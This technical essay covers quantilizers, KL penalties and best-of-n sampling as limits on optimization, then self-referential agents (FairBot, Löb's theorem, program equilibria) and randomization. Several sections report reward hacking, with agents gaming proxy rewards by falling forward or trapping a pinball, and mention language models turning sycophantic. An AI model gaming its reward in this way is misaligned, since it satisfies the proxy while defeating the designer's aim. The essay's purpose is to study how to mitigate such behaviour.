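Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the reward given to the agent differed from the designer's real aim. In one, a robot was meant to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner learned to lean and fall over. In a pinball game, the learner could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better at the real aim than the reinforcement learners in all three tasks.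 A 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. Only the pinball task met the conditions of the cost bound, so the theory did not predict where quantilizers would help. The training only approximated quantilization because it used a limited set of demonstrations.

### Small changes in the reward

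The cost bound doesn't make the agent's behaviour continuous in its utility. In the four-action example, suppose the second action's utility is 9.99 instead of 8. If it rises to 10.01, the top two actions swap places and a quarter of the probability moves from the old top action to the new one. The expected cost falls from 0.625 to 0.375 because the costly action is now second, and the bound holds both before and after the change. With q = 1/4, all the probability would move.

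The highest expected utility that the caps allow is much more stable. If each action's utility changes by at most ε, every distribution's expected utility changes by at most ε, so this maximum also changes by at most ε.

Ordinary maximizers also combine a stable value with an unstable policy. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how the optimal policy in reinforcement learning depends on the reward. Let λ be the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If no reward changes by more than ε, the value of each action under optimal play changes by at most ε/(1 − λ). But suppose m actions tie for best in some state. Xu raises the value of one of them by ε and works backward to find rewards that produce the new values. These rewards differ from the originals by at most (1 + λ)ε, but they make that action the only best one. A policy that chooses evenly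 among the best actions therefore moves (m − 1)/m of its probability to that action, however small ε is.

Such a jump can be useful. If a language model's reward depends only on whether its answer is correct, long and short arguments for the correct answer earn the same reward, and a tiny penalty for length makes the shortest one optimal. Xu also uses the theory to explain unwelcome changes, such as a model suddenly becoming sycophantic or no longer following formatting instructions. But the theorem is about exactly optimal policies. Training adjusts a model gradually and may never reach the optimum, so a jump in the optimum doesn't show that the trained model will change abruptly.

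A quantilizer's policy can be continuous where a maximizer's is not, if the base distribution is spread over many actions with different utilities. Suppose again that actions are numbers from 0 to 1 with a uniform base distribution, and let U(a) = a. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the numbers above 0.9. If no utility changes by more than 0.001, only numbers between 0.898 and 0.9 can enter the top tenth. They have a base probability of 0.002, so at most 0.002/0.1, or 2%, of the quantilizer's probability moves to new actions. The policy can still jump if many actions are tied at the cutoff, because a tiny change in their utilities can then determine which of them the quantilizer samples from.

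### Quantilizers facing each other

When several quantilizers interact, each one's ranking of its actions depends on what the others do, and a small change in their behaviour can reverse it. They still have an equilibrium if each has finitely many actions and a fixed base distribution pᵢ. Quantilizer i may choose any distribution that gives each action a probability of at most pᵢ(a)/qᵢ, and these distributions form a non-empty, compact, convex set. Expected utility is linear in the agent's own probabilities and continuous in everyone's, so the best permitted distributions form a convex set, and the map from the others' distributions to this set has a closed graph. By Kakutani's theorem, there is then a combination of distributions in which each agent is a quantilizer, given what the others do.

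The quantilizer literature does not seem to state this result, but it follows from known ones. *Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games* (2025) includes a theorem about two-player games in which linear constraints limit each player's mixed strategies, and the caps are such constraints. The forum post *Distributed Cooperation* uses the same argument for more players and calls a response with the required properties a "Kakutani strategy".

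An equilibrium between quantilizers may exist only if they can choose freely between equally good actions. Suppose two 0.5-quantilizers play Matching Pennies. The first wants to match and has a 60% base probability of heads, while the second wants to mismatch and has a 50% base probability of heads. In the only equilibrium, both play heads half the time. But if they follow their base distributions whenever heads and tails are equally good, the first player plays heads 60% of the time at a tie. The second player then prefers tails, so there is no equilibrium.

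The caps can also make a player easy to exploit. If the first player's base probability of heads is 90%, its cap on tails is 0.1/0.5 = 20%, so it must play heads at least 80% of the time. The second player therefore always plays tails, and the first wins only 20% of the time. Without the caps, it could win half the time.

The cost bound does not account for how others respond to the agent's policy. Suppose a rival retaliates, at a cost of 1 to the designer, if the agent's probability of taking an aggressive action exceeds 5%. The base probability of that action is 1%, but it has the highest utility, so a 0.1-quantilizer takes it 10% of the time and the rival retaliates. If the agent had sampled from the base distribution, the rival would not have retaliated and the cost would be 0. The proof of the bound uses the same cost function c for the quantilizer and the base distribution, so it compares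 the quantilizer only with base actions taken while the rival is already retaliating.

### An adversary who chooses the cost

Vanessa Kosoy reformulated quantilization as a zero-sum game. The agent chooses a distribution Q over actions. An adversary then assigns each action a non-negative cost, with the average cost under the base distribution at most 1. The agent receives its utility minus η times the cost, where η is a fixed positive number.

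The adversary does most damage by putting the whole cost on the action that Q makes most overrepresented. The expected cost then equals the largest ratio Q(a)/p(a), so the agent should maximize

(average of U under Q) − η·(largest Q(a)/p(a)).

For any limit 1/q on the ratio, the best distribution is a q-quantilizer, so the agent only has to choose q. With the four actions above and η = 1, the best choice is q = 1/2, which gives 9 − 2 = 7. Always taking the top action gives 10 − 4 = 6, and sampling from the base distribution gives 5.25 − 1 = 4.25. When η rises past 3, the best q jumps from 1/2 to 3/4, but the value of the game changes continuously because both choices give 3 at η = 3.

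Kosoy extended this to decision processes with finitely many states and actions. A trusted reference policy replaces the base distribution, and the adversary attaches a penalty to each state. Let z(s) be the discounted share of time the agent's policy spends in state s, and z₀(s) the share under the reference policy. The agent maximizes its average reward minus η times the largest ratio z(s)/z₀(s). This objective is upper semicontinuous, so a best policy exists. If rewards are discounted geometrically, the best policy can depend on the current state alone, although it generally has to randomize. A polynomial-time algorithm can find it.

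Kosoy proved that the value of this game is a continuous function of the rewards, the transition probabilities, η and the discount factor. The function consists of finitely many pieces, each a ratio of polynomials. But the best policy can still jump, as q did when η passed 3. The method assumes that penalties add up from state to state, so it would catch the million trades that spell out a program only if the state included a record of the trades so far.

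*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the specified reward without doing what the designer wanted. The agent is trained to perform as well as possible under the worst true reward that correlates with the specified one. In several simulated environments, this method had better worst-case performance than ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes departures from a trusted policy.

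### KL penalties and softmax policies

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually control departures from the original model in another way. They subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(Q(a)/p(a)) when a is drawn from Q. For a single decision, the best policy is then

Q(a) proportional to p(a)·exp(U(a)/β).

This policy is continuous in the utilities, so it smooths the jump that a quantilizer keeps. But no cap on how much it can raise an action's probability over the base holds for all utilities. Suppose an action has a base probability of one in a million, and a faulty reward model overrates it by 30β while rating all the other actions equally. The policy multiplies the action's relative weight by exp(30), about 10 trillion, so it takes this action almost every time. A 0.01-quantilizer would take it with probability at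 most 1 in 10,000.

A small KL divergence does not imply a small ratio between an action's new probability and its base probability. Moving 1% of the probability to an action with a base probability of one in a trillion makes it 10 billion times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.22. A 0.8-quantilizer can reach about the same divergence, but it makes no action more than 1.25 times as likely.

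A related method rewards randomness by adding β times the policy's entropy to the reward. The best policy is then a softmax, the same formula as in quantal response equilibrium. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than ε, at most ε/(2β(1 − λ)) of the probability moves in any state. The policy is therefore Lipschitz in the reward, but the constant can be large. It is 500 when β = 0.1 and λ = 0.99, so a change of 0.001 in the reward could still move half of the probability. A larger β makes the constant smaller but makes the agent take inferior actions more often.

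### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from a base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. An output a can be chosen only if it is drawn at least once, which happens with probability at most n·p(a). Best-of-n therefore meets the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and it doesn't require knowing the base probabilities. However, its average utility is somewhat lower. With a uniform base distribution on [0, 1] and U(a) = a, the best of 10 averages about 0.91, while a 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95.

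The bound weakens as n grows. Suppose the quality of a model's outputs is uniform between 0 and 1, and the reward equals the quality except for one output in 1,000, which is worthless but gets the highest reward. The average quality of the chosen output is then 0.999ⁿ·n/(n + 1).

| n | Chance of a worthless output | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
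| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

A quantilizer has the same difficulty. With q at about 0.045, it averages 0.96, but with q = 0.001, it chooses only worthless outputs. The best n or q depends on how often the reward is wrong, which the developer may not know. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), one of the field's most important open problems is determining the conditions under which optimizing an imperfect reward stays safe.

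*MONA* (2025) groups quantilization with KL penalties and early stopping, and expects such methods to reach their limits in the future. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers need both a more reliable reward and less aggressive optimization, because neither is enough alone.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) modifies best-of-n by lowering the reward scores of unfamiliar outputs, where the reward model is more likely to be wrong. The method builds on random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of another, randomly initialized network. Large prediction errors indicate that an input is unlike the training data. The paper proves that this kind of penalty improves on plain best-of-n in a simplified model where the networks are linear or have two layers and training works ideally.

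## Deterministic agents with discrete outputs

Every repair so far requires an agent that can vary its response continuously or randomize. A deterministic program that prints 0 or 1 can do neither. Such programs can still respond to one another consistently, but only if some ways of responding are ruled out.

### The diagonal argument

Let A be a set of agents. Each agent observes one agent in A, possibly itself, and gives an output from a set B. Let E(a, x) be agent a's output when it observes agent x. Suppose A contains every way of responding, meaning that for every function h from A to B, some agent a has E(a, x) = h(x) for all x. Then every function from B to B has a fixed point. William Lawvere proved a much more general version in 1969.

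For the proof, take any g and consider the response h(x) = g(E(x, x)), which applies g to what x does when it observes itself. Some agent a responds in this way. When a observes itself,

E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)),

so the output E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

Suppose the outputs are 0 and 1, and let g swap them. Because g has no fixed point, no set of agents A contains every response. It always lacks the response that does the opposite of what each agent does when it observes itself. In *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, Higuchi (2025) derives Cantor's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem from the same argument. With ordinary sets and functions, A can contain every response only if there is a single possible output. But Higuchi also points out that the proof uses only one agent, the one that applies g to each agent's response to itself. A set of agents without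 it can still be large and useful.

### Garrabrant's question

The argument rules out much less if agents output probabilities in [0,1] and only continuous responses have to be represented. It then requires a fixed point only for continuous g, which Brouwer's theorem provides. The swap, for example, becomes 1 − x, which leaves 1/2 unchanged. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant asked whether a suitable space of agents exists:

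Is there a topological space X with a continuous map from X onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0,1]?

A topological space is a set with just enough structure to define continuity. The map takes each agent to its policy, which gives the probability that the agent acts when it observes any given agent. A positive answer would also make Brouwer's theorem in one dimension a special case of Lawvere's.

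The answer is no if a circle replaces [0,1], because a rotation is continuous and moves every point. The answer is also no if each policy must belong to exactly one agent and the agent must depend continuously on the policy. Lawvere's proof would then give every continuous function from [0,1] to itself a fixed point that varies continuously with the function. This is impossible for the functions max(0, min(1, y + t)), because their only fixed point is 0 when t < 0 and 1 when t > 0.

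Familiar spaces don't work either. If X is an infinite compact metric space, the agents' policies share a limit on how abruptly they can change, and some continuous policy exceeds it. A similar argument excludes Euclidean space of any finite dimension.

In *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) announced a negative answer for every space X whose policies form a space with a suitable topology. The proof appears to have a gap. It constructs a restricted model of the real numbers and needs that model to contain a continuous function from [0,1] to itself with no fixed point. But the model satisfies the axioms of RCA₀, which imply the intermediate value theorem, so every such function in it has a fixed point. The standard examples without a fixed point need at least two dimensions. Higuchi's survey, revised in October 2026, describes McCallum's work but does not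 reproduce the proofs, so the question seems to be open.

Changing the logic gives a positive answer. In *The Countable Reals*, Bauer and Hanson (2024) construct a mathematical universe in which some map takes the natural numbers onto all infinite sequences of numbers in [0,1]. If the natural numbers are the agents, then every function from agents to probabilities describes how some agent responds to agents, and Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's in a few lines. The construction starts from a sequence that Joseph Miller discovered. If program n computes a number in [0,1] from the sequence, and gets the same number however the sequence is encoded, then that number is the sequence's nth entry. The sequence resembles a reflective oracle, which must also give correct answers about programs that consult it.

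The law of excluded middle fails in this universe. Bauer and Hanson prove that no function from the real numbers to the real numbers has a jump there, because a jump would let one decide whether any two real numbers are equal. The universe therefore contains every response only because it has no threshold rules. It is unknown whether all its functions on the real numbers are continuous.

A space of continuous agents would also leave out some sensible behaviour. Suppose it contains agents that play heads in Matching Pennies with probability p whatever they observe, where p can vary continuously. For a player who wants to match, the best reply jumps from tails to heads at p = 1/2, so no agent in the space can play the best reply to every p.

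The objection rules out perfect play by a continuous agent, but such an agent can come as close to perfect play as desired. Suppose its probability of heads rises steadily from 0 to 1 as p goes from 1/2 − δ to 1/2 + δ. If a win is worth 1, the agent's expected payoff is never more than δ/4 below that of the best reply, because the wrong action lowers the expected payoff only slightly when p is close to 1/2.

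### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which the players submit programs that can read each other's code. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

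One of Tennenholtz's programs cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy and defects otherwise, so a player who switches to any other program makes the opponent defect. Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that this happens even if the only difference is an irrelevant comment in the code.

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent's code is written. It can't just run that code, because two programs that run each other never finish. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues, uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise.

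Write □P for "PA proves P". Suppose two FairBots meet, perhaps written in different styles. Let A be the sentence that the first cooperates and B the sentence that the second does. Then A is equivalent to □B, and B to □A. It may look as if both could defect, each for lack of a proof about the other. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 rules this out:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If PA proves P, it also proves that each FairBot cooperates, so each finds the proof it needs about the other and cooperates. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so both FairBots cooperate.

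The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L equivalent to □L → P. If PA proves L, it also proves □L, because proofs can be checked within PA, and so it proves P. This argument can itself be carried out in PA, so PA proves □L → □P. Together with the assumption □P → P, this gives □L → P, which is equivalent to L. So PA proves L, and therefore □L and P.

Two FairBots playing each other are in a similar position to the machine that copied a reflective oracle's answer about itself. The probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1 were all consistent for that machine, but cooperation is the only consistent outcome for the FairBots because they rely on provability.

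### Why there is no liar among modal agents

FairBot is a modal agent. A formula determines such an agent's action, and the formula may mention the opponent's behaviour, including how it treats certain simpler agents, only inside □. The modal fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved in the 1970s, implies that the equations for any two modal agents have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence.

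We can work out the solution level by level. At level 0, every statement of the form □P counts as true. At each later level, □P counts as true if P was true at all lower levels. The agents' actions appear only inside □, so each level depends only on the levels below it, which avoids circularity. The actions eventually stop changing, and if everything PA proves is true, the final actions are the ones the agents take.

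An agent that does the opposite of whatever its opponent does is not a modal agent, because its definition would have to refer to the opponent's action outside □. The nearest modal agent, Contrarian, cooperates exactly when PA does not prove that its opponent cooperates. When Contrarian plays against a copy of itself, "Contrarian cooperates" is equivalent to "PA does not prove that Contrarian cooperates". Like the sentence Kurt Gödel used in his incompleteness theorem, "Contrarian cooperates" is then true but not provable in PA, so both copies cooperate. This avoids the liar paradox because a sentence can be true without being provable.

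When FairBot meets Contrarian, the levels are as follows:

| Level | FairBot | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | defects |
| 1 | defects | defects |
| 2 and above | defects | cooperates |

Contrarian cooperates, but PA cannot prove it, so FairBot defects. If cooperating is playing heads and defecting is playing tails, this is Matching Pennies, with FairBot trying to match and Contrarian trying to mismatch, and Contrarian always wins. The actions are consistent, but they are not an equilibrium, because the player who submitted FairBot would gain by playing heads. Matching Pennies has no equilibrium without randomization, and using provability does not change that.

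FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, although it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a slightly stronger theory proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. The stronger theory is needed because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against CooperateBot. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that a modal agent that doesn't check how its opponent acts toward a third party can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot only if it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

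### Proofs of limited length

No program can decide in general whether PA proves a sentence, so FairBot as defined above needs a halting oracle. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects unless one proves that the opponent cooperates. It always halts, but two FairBotₖ agents cooperate with each other only if a short enough proof of cooperation exists.

Critch proves a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Suppose that, for all large k, PA proves that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k, then PA proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k. The logarithm appears because writing down k takes about log k characters. So two bounded FairBots cooperate if both their limits are above some threshold, even if their limits and code differ.

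The time needed to check every string of up to k characters grows exponentially with k, so this search is impractical without a better way to find proofs. The limit also makes FairBotₖ defect against an opponent if the shortest proof that the opponent cooperates has k + 1 characters.

### Responses that never decrease

Another way to do without continuity is to require that a higher input never lowers the response. Such a map is called monotone. Alfred Tarski published the relevant theorem in 1955:

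If X is a complete lattice and f: X → X is monotone, then f has a least and a greatest fixed point.

A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Both [0,1] and {0, 1} are complete lattices. Lists of the same length with entries from either set also form a complete lattice, if one list ranks at or below another when each of its entries is at or below the matching entry.

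To find the highest fixed point, let s be the least upper bound of all x with x ≤ f(x). For each such x, monotonicity gives x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(s), so f(s) is also an upper bound, and s ≤ f(s). Applying f to both sides gives f(s) ≤ f(f(s)), so f(s) is one of the points that s bounds, and f(s) ≤ s. Therefore f(s) = s. The proof uses neither continuity nor convexity.

Suppose an analyst publishes a forecast of the chance that a company will survive the year. The company has an 80% chance with outside money and a 30% chance without. Private investors might fund the company only if the forecast is at least 50%, or a public agency might rescue it only if the forecast is below 50%.

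| Forecast | Chance with investors | Chance with the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 50% or more | 80% | 30% |
| Accurate forecasts | 30% and 80% | none |

The cutoff and the size of the jump are the same in both cases, but the response jumps up with investors and down with the agency, as in the school example. The investors' response is therefore monotone, and Tarski's theorem applies to it. Two forecasts are accurate in the investors' case, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them, although the analyst's choice decides whether the company gets the money.

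Tarski's theorem is most useful when there are many forecasts or agents, or when the outputs are discrete. Higuchi gives an example with two equations that can describe a pair of programs. The first program prints 1 if either switch p is on or the second prints 1. The second prints 1 if switch q is on and the first prints 1. If only q is on, both can print 0 or both can print 1. If both switches are on, both programs must print 1, and repeatedly updating both outputs from (0, 0) gives (1, 0) and then (1, 1).

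With n such programs, this procedure finds the lowest solution in at most n rounds, because every round that changes anything turns at least one 0 into a 1. With infinitely many possible values, a jump can still prevent convergence to a fixed point. Let f(x) = x/2 + 1/4 for x below 1/2, and f(x) = 3/4 otherwise. This map is monotone and its only fixed point is 3/4. Starting from 0, the procedure gives 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, which approach 1/2 but never reach it. Starting from 1, it reaches 3/4 in one step.

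Relabelling outputs can make some decreasing responses monotonically increasing. If two programs each print the opposite of the other's output, the outputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) are both consistent, and swapping the names of one program's outputs turns both responses into copying. Relabelling can't help three programs in a ring, each printing the opposite of the next one's output. They have no consistent outputs, because the first would have to print the opposite of its own output. Relabelling also fails in Matching Pennies, where one player's best reply is to copy and the other's is to do the opposite. Swapping the names of one player's actions only exchanges these roles.

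### Simulation that sometimes stops

A small amount of randomness can replace the search for proofs. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) studies a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each program stops the chain with probability ε. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/ε programs (20 if ε is 0.05). The last program cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate even though their programs use randomness.

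To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose a player switches to a program that cooperates with probability c. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability

ε + (1 − ε)·c.

With the payoffs above, the player who switched gets an average of 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)·c. If ε is below 1/2, this average reaches its maximum of 2 at c = 1. With ε = 0.05, always defecting earns 1.1.

Plain copying returns every c unchanged, so every probability is a fixed point, and the simulation never ends. Adding a chance ε of stopping makes the response to c a contraction with constant 1 − ε, and its only fixed point is c = 1. The randomness also allows a consistent probability for a program that does the opposite of its opponent. If a program outputs 1 with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and outputs the opposite, then against a copy of itself it outputs 1 with probability 1/(2 − ε), or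 about 51% for ε = 0.05. This is close to the even mixture that a reflective oracle gives the liar machine.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program, which simulates its opponent, and a proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate, because it either does so outright or copies FairBot. So if PA proves that Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and Oesterheld's program is then certain to cooperate too. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does prove that Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate, and so FairBot cooperates.

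With three players, each program must simulate two others, and the simulations can multiply faster than they stop. If each program stops independently with probability ε and otherwise starts two more, the probability that the process ends is ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below 1/2. For ε = 0.05, this is about 5%. If all the programs read the same random numbers, they can stop at the same depth, and then the process ends with probability 1.

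*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) develops programs of this kind for any number of players. They still halt if one player substitutes another program, as long as the new program halts whenever the original would have. With shared randomness, they can achieve essentially any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on that player. Without it, their range of outcomes is smaller, though still wider than that of Oesterheld's original program, and the paper also proves that no programs relying on simulation alone can then achieve the full range that Tennenholtz's copy-checking programs can.

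## What randomization requires

The programs that simulate each other cooperate only because they can draw random numbers. Calibrated forecasts and stable mixtures also depend on random draws. How much a draw helps depends on what others can see of it.

### Who sees the coin

If a player in Matching Pennies tosses a fair coin, they win half the time on average, even against an opponent who knows the probabilities. If the opponent sees the coin before choosing, the player always loses. Ordinary calibration fails in the same way when forecasts leak, but other guarantees depend on different conditions:

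| Guarantee | Others react to the probabilities | Others react to the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Winning half of all games of Matching Pennies | holds | fails |
| Ordinary calibration | holds | fails |
| A nearly stable mixture of models exists | can fail | holds |
| A quantilizer's cost bound | can fail | holds |

Like stable mixtures, the cost bound still holds when others can see which action was drawn, because an action's cost can include whatever they do after seeing it.

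A stable mixture may not exist if the school from the earlier example responds to the average forecast under the developer's lottery instead of the forecast drawn. Suppose the school helps everyone if this average is at most 1/2 and nobody otherwise. If the average is at most 1/2, everyone graduates, so a fixed forecast of 1 has zero loss, while the mixture's expected squared error is at least 1/4. If the average is higher, nobody graduates, so a fixed forecast of 0 has zero loss, while the mixture's expected squared error is more than 1/4. Every mixture's expected loss is therefore at least 1/4 higher than that of some fixed forecast, so no mixture is stable.

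A responder can also penalize mixing itself. Nozick stipulated in a footnote to his 1969 paper that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees that someone will consciously randomize, it leaves the opaque box empty. If the opaque box would otherwise hold 10 and the transparent box holds 5, someone who takes only the opaque box with probability p earns 5(1 − p) on average, unless p is exactly 1. The penalty matters little here, because always taking one box is still the best policy and always taking both is still the only ratifiable one. It matters more where an agent needs to mix, as in Death in Damascus. In Matching Pennies, the opponent can't impose such a penalty, because heads and tails are the only replies and a fair coin does equally well against both.

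Computer scientists have studied visible random draws in online algorithms, which must handle each request before they know the next. An algorithm is c-competitive if its cost is, roughly, at most c times the lowest cost possible in hindsight. *On the power of randomization in on-line algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) showed that randomness helps very little against an opponent who adapts to the algorithm's past choices. If the opponent can also wait until the end to work out the best response to its own requests, randomness doesn't help at all, because whenever a randomized algorithm is c-competitive against this opponent, some deterministic algorithm is too.

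In a finite game where nothing is hidden, one side has a strategy that always wins. If the opponent had such a strategy, it would also beat a randomized algorithm, whatever the coins showed. So if a randomized algorithm can succeed against the opponent, a deterministic one can too. Boyar, Ellen and Larsen (2020), in *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries*, found that this need not be true of distributed algorithms, which run on several processors.

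Eliezer Yudkowsky argued more broadly in the post *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* that "noise hath no power". When a randomized algorithm beats a deterministic one, he looks for something stupid in the deterministic one. A reply, *Can noise have power?*, points out that an adversary can exploit any weakness in a deterministic algorithm, while a randomized one does about as well against an adversary as on ordinary inputs. But this advantage disappears if the adversary can predict the random number generator.

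### Why an agent would mix

An agent with a secret coin may still have no reason to toss it. In the earlier version of Matching Pennies, with prizes of 9 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, the second player chooses heads 10% of the time in equilibrium. The first player then earns 0.9 on average from either action, and so from any mixture of the two. Only an even mixture keeps the second player indifferent, but the first player gains nothing by choosing it.

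Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, concludes that standard decision theory sometimes permits a coin toss but never requires one. Some other theories do require one. In his example, a traveller chooses between a quick trip with a tight connection and a slower, safer one. She knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%, and she wants the highest expected utility in the worst case. Suppose the quick trip is worth 1 without a delay and 0 with one, and the slow trip is worth 0.2 without a delay and 0.9 with one. The worst-case expected utilities are then 0.3 for the quick trip, 0.34 for the slow trip and 0.495 for a fair coin, so she strictly prefers the coin. But if it comes up "quick", her worst case falls to 0.3 and she wishes she had booked the slow trip, so she has to commit to following the coin before she sees how it lands.

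In 1973 John Harsanyi gave a different answer, now known as the purification theorem. Suppose each player in the game above also gets a small private bonus for playing heads, drawn independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. In equilibrium, the first player chooses heads if their bonus is above about −0.008, and the second if theirs is above about 0.080. Neither is indifferent except exactly at the cutoff. But each player's choice still looks random to the other, who can't see the bonus. The first player chooses heads 54% of the time and the second about 10.1%. If the bonuses are ten times smaller, the figures are 50.4% and 10.0%, close to the original equilibrium.

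This is a form of smoothing. Each player switches actions abruptly at a cutoff, but because the bonus varies, the probability of heads changes gradually with the opponent's behaviour. Harsanyi proved that for almost all finite games, every equilibrium is a limit of equilibria like these, in which no player deliberately randomizes.

The theorem has limits:

- The private information has to be independent enough. Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal showed this in 1982 with a game of Matching Pennies in which each player sees a number that doesn't affect the payoffs. The pair of numbers is uniform over all pairs between 0 and 1 in which the first is no larger than the second. Each number carries information about the other, and the game has no equilibrium without coin tosses.
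- Games that unfold over time can be exceptions. V. Bhaskar studied a society in which each young person decides whether to give to the old and sees only whether the previous generation gave. In one equilibrium, people who saw no gift randomize. Small private differences in generosity cannot reproduce this.
- The information has to stay private. If an opponent can read a program's code and its bonus is in the code, the opponent can predict its action exactly. If the bonus never changes, an opponent can also learn the action by watching repeated play.

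A player's private information can also include a random number that has nothing to do with the payoffs. Greinecker and Podczeck (2013), in *Purification and Independence*, use such numbers to turn mixed strategies into deterministic functions of private information. A program with a secret random seed works the same way. The seed hides the random draw from other players, but it doesn't give the player a reason to choose actions with the right probabilities.

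Philip Reny and Arthur Robson's *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* (2004) gives a reason to randomize by assuming that opponents might discover a player's probabilities. Suppose the opponent in ordinary Matching Pennies has a 1% chance of discovering them and otherwise plays heads and tails equally often. A player who always chooses heads then wins 49.5% of the time, because an opponent who finds out will always win. A player who mixes evenly wins 50% of the time, so mixing is strictly better. If the opponent instead discovered which side the player had randomly chosen, mixing would be no better than always choosing heads.

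### Paying for honest advice

A decision maker sometimes has to randomize to get honest advice. In a decision market, experts forecast what would happen under each available action, and the decision maker then chooses an action. Only forecasts about the chosen action can be scored, because nobody sees what the other actions would have led to.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays an expert twice the amount by which they reduce the squared error of the forecast for the chosen action.

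Suppose the company uses a threshold rule and picks the action with the higher forecast. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because it hasn't changed the wind forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The expert therefore does better by lying, and the company makes the worse investment.

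The company can remove this incentive by giving both actions a positive probability and dividing each payment by the probability of the action taken. If it chooses solar 10% of the time, it pays ten times as much for an improved solar forecast, so the expert expects to earn 2/9 for the correction whatever the probability is. Lying about wind no longer earns anything extra and costs the expert 0.32 on average.

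The company must then sometimes choose solar, even though it now knows that wind is better. It can make this rare, but only by risking larger payments:

| Probability of choosing solar | Overall chance of a profit | Payment if solar makes a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.33% | 6.7 |
| 1% | 39.93% | 67 |
| 0.1% | 39.99% | 667 |

If solar makes a profit, the expert owes the company the same amount. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the worst-case loss is unbounded if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero.

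They also prove that a decision market gives experts a strict incentive to be honest only if every action has a positive probability of being chosen, whatever the final forecast. If the company never chose solar after some final forecast, two experts who disagreed only about solar would expect the same payment for any given report, so honesty could not be strictly best for both. With a single expert and no market, the company can give an action zero probability after certain forecasts, but each of these has other forecasts arbitrarily close to it after which every action must have a positive probability.

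The obvious objection is that a company won't knowingly make a bad investment just to test a forecast. Chen and colleagues call such behaviour "simply not credible". If experts expect the company to choose wind regardless of its stated rule, they again have an incentive to lie. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their own actions, and that training an AI system with very small probabilities takes enormous amounts of data.

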